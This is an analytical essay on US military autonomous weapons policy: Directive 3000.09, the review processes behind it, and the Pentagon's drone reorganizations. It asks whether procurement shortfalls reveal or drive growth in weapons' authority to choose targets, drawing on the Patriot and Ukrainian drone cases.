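A delay in mission software would be much better evidence for the slow-handover reading, provided the cause was technical. If the Air Force put off its 2027 choice because all three vendors' software kept confusing friendly and hostile aircraft, pilots would have good reason to approve every shot themselves, and would probably do so for years. A delay caused by a losing bidder's challenge to the award or a dispute over license fees would only show a contracting problem.

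On the separate-causes reading, on-time delivery would show that the Air Force can fund, build and maintain these jets. It would probably also show some trust in the flight software, because pilots would be flying close to the jets. It would not show that anyone had allowed the jets to attack without human approval, and a fleet that needs that approval for every shot would not demonstrate creep.

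A large fleet built to a common software standard might make creep easier later on, because it could receive new functions quickly and a change of policy would affect hundreds of jets at once. People worried about machine authority therefore have a fair reason to care about the schedule. But officials would still have to decide separately to change the rule, and the delivery date doesn't determine whether or when they will.

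A skeptic might argue that the early contracts show no growth in machine authority because humans still control the weapons. That argument treats the rule on weapons as more important than the number of systems. The skeptic should apply the same standard to Replicator and treat its shortfall in numbers as weaker evidence about machine authority than the rule on weapons.

The most informative change would be in the parameters pilots are allowed to set, such as permission for a jet to attack any hostile aircraft within a defined block of airspace, though even that would give the jets only tactical authority.

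## How a weapon is given decision authority

A pilot sets a weapon's parameters only after designers, lawyers, testers, senior officials and commanders have all had a say in what it may do. A refusal by any of them can keep the weapon from choosing its own targets. Few of these people control how many copies the military buys, and most would decide the same way for 300 copies as for 3,000.

### From design to operator settings

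Suppose the Army wants an attack drone that recognizes tanks. In one version, an operator picks a tank on a screen and the drone homes in on it. In the other, the drone searches a marked area and attacks any enemy tank it finds. Both versions could use the same airframe, camera and even recognition software.

| Step | Who decides | Does buying more drones matter? | Can authority rise without new hardware? |
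|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Program office and manufacturer | No | Yes, if engineers add target selection to the software |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | No | Only after lawyers review the change |
| Testing | Service testers and the Pentagon's operational test office | Yes, since testers need drones to fly | Only after testers check the change |
| Senior review | Three top Pentagon officials | No | Only with new approval, if the change is substantial |
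| Rules of engagement | Defense secretary and senior commanders | Not directly | Yes, by order |
| Commander's orders | The commander | Possibly, if there are too many drones to supervise | Yes, by order |
| Operator settings | The operator | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes, within the commander's orders |

A weapon's design limits what everyone later in the chain can choose. If the engineers leave out a radio link, no commander can insist on approving each target while the weapon is in flight. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or obtain more input from an operator.

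The services must also carry out a legal review whenever they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, with particular attention to the law of war. A drone that cannot tell a tank from an ambulance would probably fail this review, regardless of how many the Army wanted. An update that turned the first version of the drone into the second would require a new review because it would be a modification.

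Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and test it again when engineers change the software. They must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram any AI with new data, partly to correct unintended behavior. Rapid reprogramming is sensible for safety, but it also makes it easier to add functions.

Once a weapon is in service, an order alone can change its decision authority. Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom troops may use force, and commanders add their own limits. If a commander lets the second version of the drone search a square 5 kilometers on a side instead of 1 kilometer, the area grows 25-fold, and if tanks are equally common throughout, the software chooses among 25 times as many.

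The directive limits such orders by requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. They also may not turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without approval from Washington. An order can therefore widen a weapon's authority a good deal within its approved category, but cannot lawfully move it into a new one.

### The directive's categories

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before announcing Replicator. The update lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise program offices, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change"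 at the time. Breaking Defense also quoted him as saying that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. If an operator can watch and stop the attack, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects either individual targets or a specific group of them, but the software may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets and time the shot.

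Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a group of targets. A particular formation of tanks is a group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator selects a column of eight tanks and lets a drone pick which one to hit, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous. An uncrewed wingman would also be semi-autonomous if a fighter pilot selected a flight of four enemy jets and let it choose which to fire at first. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore have some authority to choose targets, but only among those a person has already selected.

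The categories also depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. These weapons lack only the permission to do so, which strongly supports the separate-causes reading.

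Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment without controlling the weapon manually, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

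This flexibility has a practical defense, since a crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond while the planners of a raid have days. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous. The ambiguity makes creep possible because officials could come to regard less and less human involvement as appropriate without changing the policy's text.

### Senior review

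Most autonomous weapons outside four exempt uses need approval from top officials twice. The first review comes before formal development, which for smaller programs starts after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The second review comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

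At the first review, these officials examine the design and the plans, and must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The requirements for the second review, before fielding, include tests under realistic conditions, trained operators and a finished legal review. Any operational use, even of a prototype, requires this second approval, but exercises and experiments do not.

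An approval covers a type of weapon and sets no limit on quantity. Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. The Army could win approval for its tank-hunting drone, buy 300 and later buy 30,000 without another review, unless the larger force involved a change such as a new mission. A substantial change to the targeting software on the original 300 would require both reviews again.

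Four uses are exempt from senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction on targets
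- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels lets a supervised autonomous weapon protect them without senior review. Each drone boat the Navy deploys adds to what such a weapon may defend, so delays in deploying the boats would postpone some machine authority even if the cause were unrelated to autonomy, such as a shortage of motors. The effect is probably small, and it concerns defense rather than attack.

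The 24,000 counter-drone systems that the Pentagon delivered to the Middle East in 2026 could be exempt from senior review if they select targets under an operator's supervision. Hegseth's guidance on such systems is meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Machine target selection could therefore spread widely in base defense without senior review of any weapon.

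The deputy defense secretary can also waive senior review for urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. Hicks held that power while promising thousands of drones within two years. Whether or not she used it, she had both a delivery target to meet and the power to waive an important check on weapons' decision authority. Human Rights Watch objected to the waivers in 2023. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each one.

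### Whether a human must be in the loop

The directive has no general rule that a human must be in the loop, and it does not use that phrase. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for weapons that need no further human intervention. It says US policy does not prohibit "out of the loop" weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

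In June 2026, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This misdescribes the directive's text, but it could be true of practice if the Pentagon has so far chosen to have a person select every target. The official may also have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon. By that definition, even the drone that hunts for tanks on its own has a human in the loop.

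The Air Force allows only a human to release the weapons of its uncrewed jets, which is stricter than the Pentagon's directive requires. This is a practice, which is easier to abandon than a written prohibition. The service could let the jets choose what to attack without breaking Pentagon policy, provided it obtained senior approval or a waiver.

### What outsiders can see

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said it had not yet required senior review of any weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Perhaps nobody had tried to build a weapon that needed review, or every candidate fit an exemption. Program offices may also have avoided the process. Lawfare describes leaders in the department who saw the review as, in effect, a bureaucratic barricade to autonomous systems. If they dropped ideas for such systems for that reason, the policy restrained machine authority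 without causing a procurement shortfall, much as the Navy's downgraded strike drone never counted as a missed delivery.

The department has disclosed little since then. DefenseScoop (2023) found that it had said little about reviews nine months after the revised directive took effect. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described it as "largely unforthcoming" about how the policy applied to specific weapons. Congress should know more because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must send the defense committees an annual report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

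Officials' silence about particular weapons is almost no evidence about how fast weapons are gaining decision authority, because officials would probably stay silent whether they had approved none or ten. It also makes shortfalls harder to interpret. If a drone arrived a year late because one of three officials would not approve it, the public might learn only that it was late.

### The order to revise the directive

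On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. If an aircraft enters service in 2028, the rules on its use could go through ten reviews by 2038, so its authority on delivery is a poor guide to its authority over its lifetime.

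The same memorandum also orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their procurement processes within 120 days so that they can bring in advanced AI models quickly, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the aim as faster adoption of systems that are also robust, steerable and controllable. If both parts of the memorandum succeed, deliveries and machine authority could rise together because the same leaders wanted both, even if neither caused the other.

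Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might close their bases or airspace to American forces in response, and an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to bring this about. Even a military indifferent to civilian harm would therefore have a reason for restraint. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he also thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

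The 90 days ended on September 3. No new directive appears to have been publicly reported by early December. On December 2, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new drone command without mentioning a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publicizing it. The law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, but that notice need not be public. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules, though it may no longer be in force.

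If the revision is late, that delay is more relevant to decision authority than late drones are, because it holds up the rules on authority. But it would be weak evidence of caution unless officials were arguing over what machines should be allowed to do. Other guidance has already changed. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way for AI to play a larger part in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting.

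### The Senate draft and the test office

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. If Congress released any of those records, they would be much better evidence of machine authority than delivery counts.

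The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Requiring supervision is also weaker than requiring approval, since a person who can stop an attack need not have authorized it. The draft is firmest on nuclear weapons, where it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so.

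The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June, and its provisions could still change before the two chambers agreed on a final text. If the provisions became law, the Pentagon could no longer rewrite those parts of its policy on its own.

The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers, senior reviewers might wait longer for evidence, which would delay the weapons. If the reviewers accepted less evidence instead, on-time delivery would be a weaker sign that officials had good reason to trust the weapons.

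### A limit set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict authority. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions.

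In this case, the procurement contract also limited what machines could do. If a dispute like this delayed a weapon, the cause would be a disagreement over autonomy, with the military seeking more freedom than the supplier would allow. The shortfall would then be evidence that weapons' decision authority was growing fast. Such a limit is also fragile, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier that will accept its terms.

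### Where buying and permission meet

Procurement and permission are most closely connected before a weapon is fielded. Senior review comes before both development and fielding, so a refusal can stop a weapon from arriving at all, and the result looks like any other procurement shortfall. But a delay in senior review is less reassuring than it seems, because a weapon reaches review only if someone in the military wants it to choose targets.

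Suppose a program has a 10% chance of falling short because of senior review if weapons' decision authority is growing slowly. If authority is growing fast, the chance might be 8%, because reviewers are more willing to approve each weapon but program offices also submit more of them. Such a shortfall would raise the probability of slow growth from 50% to only about 56%. A refusal would be stronger evidence of slow growth than a long wait for approval.

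Deadlines also influence how much authority a delivered weapon has. An office with two years to deliver has good reason to choose semi-autonomous weapons, which need neither of the two senior approvals. Replicator's planners were under that pressure, although they may have preferred such weapons anyway because the weapons were nearly ready. A program can therefore deliver on time partly because its weapons have little authority, while a program whose weapons have more authority is delayed in review. Comparing their delivery records would then wrongly suggest that the first program was handing more decisions to machines.

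After fielding, the connection is much looser, because orders, settings and reviewed software changes can all widen a weapon's authority without another purchase.

The directive covers little of the upper levels of upward creep. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, which leaves out most software that helps headquarters plan a campaign. Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise, planning software could gain authority over which targets to strike, and in what order, without the senior review that a single tank-hunting drone would need.

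## Whether shortfalls lead to more authority

A shortfall could be a sign that machines are gaining authority slowly now, but it could also cause them to gain it faster later. Officials might respond to a missed target by creating new organizations with more money and looser rules. In combat, a force short of drones or operators might let each drone do more on its own.

### From Replicator to a new command

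The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that by November 2025 it had moved Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal connected this move to the missed target, according to a summary by the radio station WJBC. The Journal reported that the drone effort had fallen short of expectations and that the new group had less than two years to deliver.

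The group started with about $225 million, according to Trimble's Aviation Week article *Debrief*. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, more than 240 times as much. But the administration was relying on reconciliation, a separate budget procedure, for $350 billion of its total defense request. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that none of the congressional spending bills included that $350 billion and listed the group's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses.

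The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the group instead, according to its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion in regular funding, spread across the military services. The Senate bill was still a draft on November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, so neither amount was law yet. Even $3 billion is less than 6% of the request, though it is more than 13 times the $225 million the group began with.

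The Senate Appropriations Committee also criticized the "lagging pace of acquisitions" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and recommended steady annual funding over one-time sums. The Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the July 2025 spending law almost a year after it passed. More money after a shortfall may therefore not even produce more drones quickly.

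On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put one official in charge of most uncrewed programs, including the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the counter-drone task force. He justified the change partly by writing in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The official can direct budgets and contracts and decide when a system is ready for mass production, but does not control the largest acquisition programs.

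Three months later, on September 30, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare. In a November 30 memo, its leaders set October 1, 2027, as the target for initial operation and January 7 as the deadline for nominating a commander, Vincent reported.

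The command needs legislation. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar robotics command in its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, but Congress had not passed the bill by September 3, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Project Agincourt team was still planning to consult Congress about the command's powers in December.

Replicator's shortfall was probably only one of several reasons for these changes. Trump ordered the Pentagon to buy more American drones on June 6, 2025, and on July 10 Hegseth issued a memo to carry out that order, both before Replicator's deadline. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* links the timing of the June 2026 memo to pressure from Congress for a robotics command. Hegseth presented the new command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and cited Ukraine's ability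 to adapt. Much of this would probably have happened even if Replicator had delivered on time.

### Whether the reorganization changed what machines may decide

As far as public documents show, none of these steps authorized a weapon to make a decision it could not make before. The transfer changed who manages Replicator, and the budget request concerned how much the group could buy. Hegseth specified that the portfolio manager's power to direct other organizations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The new command's approved mission covers building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, adapting them and making the enemy spend more than the United States does, and it does not mention decision authority.

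Some of the language is easy to misread. In Vincent's paraphrase, Hegseth wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, but these are people's decisions about what to buy and how to adapt it. Project Agincourt's leaders wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", meaning delegate the secretary's powers to the command, not to machines.

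Officials have repeatedly cited slow deliveries as a reason for reorganizing. When the Navy created its own manager for robotic systems in August 2026, it blamed fragmented practices that had "slowed delivery to the warfighter" (U.S. Navy, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager*, 2026). No official appears to have publicly cited a shortfall as a reason to let machines decide more. This is only weak evidence against the institutional route, because officials might make that argument only in classified discussions. Trump's June order to revise Directive 3000.09 could change what machines may decide, but nothing public ties it to Replicator's missed target.

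The reorganization could still loosen the checks on authority indirectly. Hegseth made the portfolio manager responsible both for delivering drones quickly and for setting their safety standards and overseeing their operational tests. In the same memo, he wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager under pressure to make up for a shortfall has a reason to accept less testing, which would leave senior reviewers with less evidence for refusing a weapon. But the manager can also stop any system from being fielded, to the extent the law allows.

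Three of the four officials who take part in the directive's two senior reviews also sit on the board that advises the manager. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition. The deputy secretary, who can waive the reviews, chairs the board and is the manager's boss. Sitting on the board may let these officials learn about problems earlier. The deputy secretary will also receive monthly progress updates and quarterly briefings on production and test results, and news of late deliveries could make a waiver more tempting. The memo does not list the fourth reviewer, the under secretary for policy, as a board member. That official still leads on policy but must coordinate any policy on uncrewed systems with the manager.

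Outsiders may find it harder to tell whether any of this has loosened the checks, because the manager can also decide which information about the programs to classify.

A combatant command is closer to the use of force than a portfolio manager is. It could help choose the drones and also influence the orders they fight under. The Senate's version would be responsible for "operational employment through other combatant commands", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision*. The association, an airpower advocacy group, opposes the idea, partly because it could separate the drones from the commanders responsible for the fight's outcome. The people who set a drone's default permissions might then not answer for its attacks. An organization that exists to promote autonomous warfare might also favor wider permissions, although it would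 still have to follow the directive.

Congress might expand the organization and tighten the rules at the same time. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the proposed Senate command would have special powers over testing. The same bill would also put review and human supervision of autonomous weapons into law. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes lawmakers as trying to "both bound and bolster" the Pentagon's use of AI. If both provisions passed, the response to slow fielding would include a larger drone organization with less freedom to change the rules on its own.

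### One hundred operators and a thousand drones

Suppose a force has 100 operators and 1,000 attack drones, and each flight takes 30 minutes. If every drone needs one operator's full attention, the force can make 200 attacks an hour. Suppose instead that software flies the drones, and an operator spends only three minutes on each one, checking its target and approving the attack. The same 100 operators can approve 2,000 attacks an hour, enough to use the entire stock in half an hour. The drones have much more autonomy, but a person still decides on every attack.

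This works only if the targets appear at regular intervals. If an enemy column comes into view and all ten of an operator's drones find targets at once, the operator needs 30 minutes to review them properly. If the targets will be behind cover in five minutes, the operator can finish only one review. The commander can give up the other nine attacks, cut each review to 30 seconds, or let the drones attack without approval. Letting them attack without approval openly gives them the authority to decide. With 30-second reviews, the formal rule stays the same, but the operator has little time to notice that a target is an ambulance.

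The table shows how the time available for each review changes with the number of drones and operators, assuming all targets appear together and stay exposed for five minutes.

| Operators | Drones | Drones per operator | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 100 seconds |
| 30 | 1,000 | 33 | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 300 | 10 | 30 seconds |

Operators therefore have more time for each drone when drones are short, and less when operators are. If both fall by 70%, the time per drone stays the same. Replicator's shortfall was in drones, so on this argument it should have reduced the pressure to delegate, unless the units that received the drones had an even greater shortage of trained people. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of people needed to operate thousands of systems as an open issue for Congress.

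The pressure to give machines more authority could return when the missing drones arrive. If a force with 100 operators goes from 300 drones to 1,000 without training anyone new, the time per target falls from 100 seconds to 30. A rush to make up for a shortfall could therefore increase machine authority more than the shortfall did, particularly if factories expand faster than training schools. More operators would ease the problem, and Hegseth has announced new career paths for drone specialists. Project Agincourt planned to give the services direction on those paths by December 4, 2026. The Pentagon is also developing software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet. This would help with flying and coordination but would not necessarily give that person more time to judge targets.

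But a shortage of drones can also give a commander a reason to remove the final human approval, because each drone that fails to attack is a larger loss. Suppose a commander needs 200 attacks by nightfall, and jamming cuts the radio link on 60% of flights before the operator can give final approval. With 1,000 drones, 400 keep their links, which is more than enough, but with 300, only 120 do. If the commander lets drones attack without approval after losing contact, as many as 300 can attack.

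The amount of authority the drones gain depends on when the link fails. If the operator has selected a tank, the drone only has to finish the attack, and it can still count as semi-autonomous under the directive. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. If the link fails before the operator has selected a target, the drone must choose one itself or turn back. A force short of drones would probably start by letting them finish attacks on targets an operator has selected, because that needs no senior review.

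### Why scarcity can also mean closer control

Commanders may supervise a scarce system more closely because losses are hard to replace. Even the Pentagon's tolerance for losing attritable drones depends partly on having plenty of them. A force that loses ten drones a day would use up 3,000 in 300 days and 300 in 30. A commander who had to make 300 last through a campaign might save them for important targets and have a person choose each target.

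A vehicle's price has a similar effect. Suppose an hour of an operator's attention costs $100. For a $5,000 drone, that hour pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of losing the drone by at least 2 percentage points. For a $40 million vessel, such as those the Navy ordered in September 2026, a reduction of 1 in 400,000 is enough. Having someone watch is therefore almost always worthwhile for the vessel but may not be for the drone.

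This calculation includes only the loss of the machine. A cheap drone that kills civilians does as much harm as an expensive one, so a commander concerned mainly with wrongful attacks has the same reason to approve each target in both cases. Closer control can also mean supervising a vessel's route while leaving its defensive weapons on automatic. The Air Force allows only a human to release its uncrewed jets' weapons, which fits the argument from scarcity, but it has not given cost as its reason.

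The balance between these pressures depends heavily on whether the force is at war. In peacetime, a unit with 300 drones instead of 1,000 can wait for the rest, train with what it has and keep a person in charge of every attack, because it does not need to carry out hundreds of attacks in a day. A force that entered a war over Taiwan with the same shortage could not wait and would have a much stronger reason to let its remaining drones finish attacks on their own.

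## Cases where numbers and authority moved apart

Ukraine builds millions of drones, yet its forces increasingly let them complete attacks without human control. A shortage of weapons therefore cannot be the only reason militaries give them more authority. For decades, warships have carried small numbers of guns that can fire at an incoming missile without human approval.

### Many or few, much or little

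Several well-known weapons are numerous but closely controlled, or scarce but free to choose targets. That is the opposite of what we would expect if authority rose and fell with numbers. "Many" and "few" in this table are relative to the type of weapon, since a few hundred is a lot for large aircraft but very few for hand-carried drones.

| | Little authority over force | Much authority over force |
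|---|---|---|
| Many systems | Piloted attack drones in Ukraine; Predators and Reapers | No confirmed case |
| Few systems | Replicator's drones, as far as anyone has disclosed; the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen | Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode |

The United States operated hundreds of remotely flown Predators and Reapers, and their crews decided when to fire. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that get past its other defenses, and Aegis connects a ship's radars to its missiles. Both have automatic modes because a crew may have only seconds to react, regardless of how many ships carry the systems.

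These few cases were chosen because numbers and authority did not move together in them. They show that the two don't always move together, but not how often they do. If numbers and authority moved together in 80 of every 100 weapon programs, anyone looking for exceptions would still find 20. Governments also keep many rules on the use of force secret, so some weapons may have more authority than the table suggests.

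A change in one weapon's authority over a short period is better evidence than a comparison between weapons, because the equipment stays the same. The best-documented example is Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defense system.

### How Patriot gained and lost authority

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

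That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was impressed and relied on the mode more heavily after the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) described control shifting "by degrees" over 25 years, from operating the weapon to supervising it. The Army upgraded Patriot several times in that period, but the system gained authority because of a new mission and growing confidence, neither of which required more batteries.

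The American-led coalition took about 60 Patriot fire units into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that their operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F-18 as a ballistic missile.

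Two of the 11 engagements by US units were therefore mistakes, or 18%. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,500. An officer who had seen only the lower rate might have thought the system very safe. The board pointed out that so many batteries and flights created millions of chances for an error (60 batteries × 41,000 sorties is about 2.5 million), so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. Doubling the number of batteries would roughly double the expected accidents, even if no battery were given more authority.

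The F-18 accident happened after commanders had tried to restore a human decision. Following the loss of the Tornado, they had units put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired, but they left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. With the software still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F-18 instead. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the order amounted to permission to fire or forgot it under pressure.

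After that, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage any target without its specific permission, even in self-defense. An Army briefing recommended running the system manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. Within a campaign of about 30 days, the batteries went from firing unless someone stopped them to needing another service's approval to fire, a change that did not require removing any launchers.

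Patriot also provides a documented case in which failed autonomy led commanders to withdraw permission to use force. The public record of the Navy's drone boats contains no such case. The Patriot case supports the skeptical argument that failures hold authority back, but not the idea that counting batteries would reveal this.

The restriction made it harder to defend against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask another service for permission to fire. Hawley judged that the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. Commanders who expected another attack might have accepted the risk to friendly aircraft. Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Army had added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the software, but had not substantially lengthened their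 training.

### How jamming changed Ukraine's drones

Few weapons in recent history have multiplied as fast as Ukraine's drones. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strikes. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, put the share at more than 95%.

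Drone output rose about 900-fold while the drones had no authority to choose targets. For most of that growth, a pilot wearing goggles flew each drone all the way to its target.

Then jamming made piloted drones much less useful. An FPV drone needs a radio link for its video and controls, and a jammer drowns out the signal, usually as the drone gets close. DroneXL (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in April that jamming was causing roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash before they reached their targets.

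Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance, software that flies the last part of the attack. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. The software then tracks the vehicle through the drone's camera and steers toward it until impact, even if the radio link is lost. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range "middle-strike" drones.

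One of the main suppliers is The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose TFL-1 module costs about $70. In July, DroneXL (2026) described a new drone with this module, built with TAF Industries. Most of the public figures on terminal guidance come from companies that sell it or officials who promote it:

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which software takes over | About 400–500 meters on earlier drones; up to 1,000 meters on the new one | The New York Times and the manufacturers |
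| Range of the new drone | 15–30 km depending on the warhead; 40 km at most | Manufacturers |
| Hit rate | From 20% to 80% | Preliminary data from brigades |
| Improvement in hits | Two to four times | The Fourth Law's chief executive |
| Drones with the company's modules | Tens of thousands a month | The Defender, a Ukrainian outlet |

The hit rates don't fit the jamming figure. If 90% of piloted drones crashed, at most 10% could have hit anything, so the 20% hit rate presumably comes from places or months with less jamming. People at the front are also less enthusiastic than the companies. A drone operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. The operator may have been using an older version, since the makers say the new drone can follow a vehicle moving at 80 km/h.

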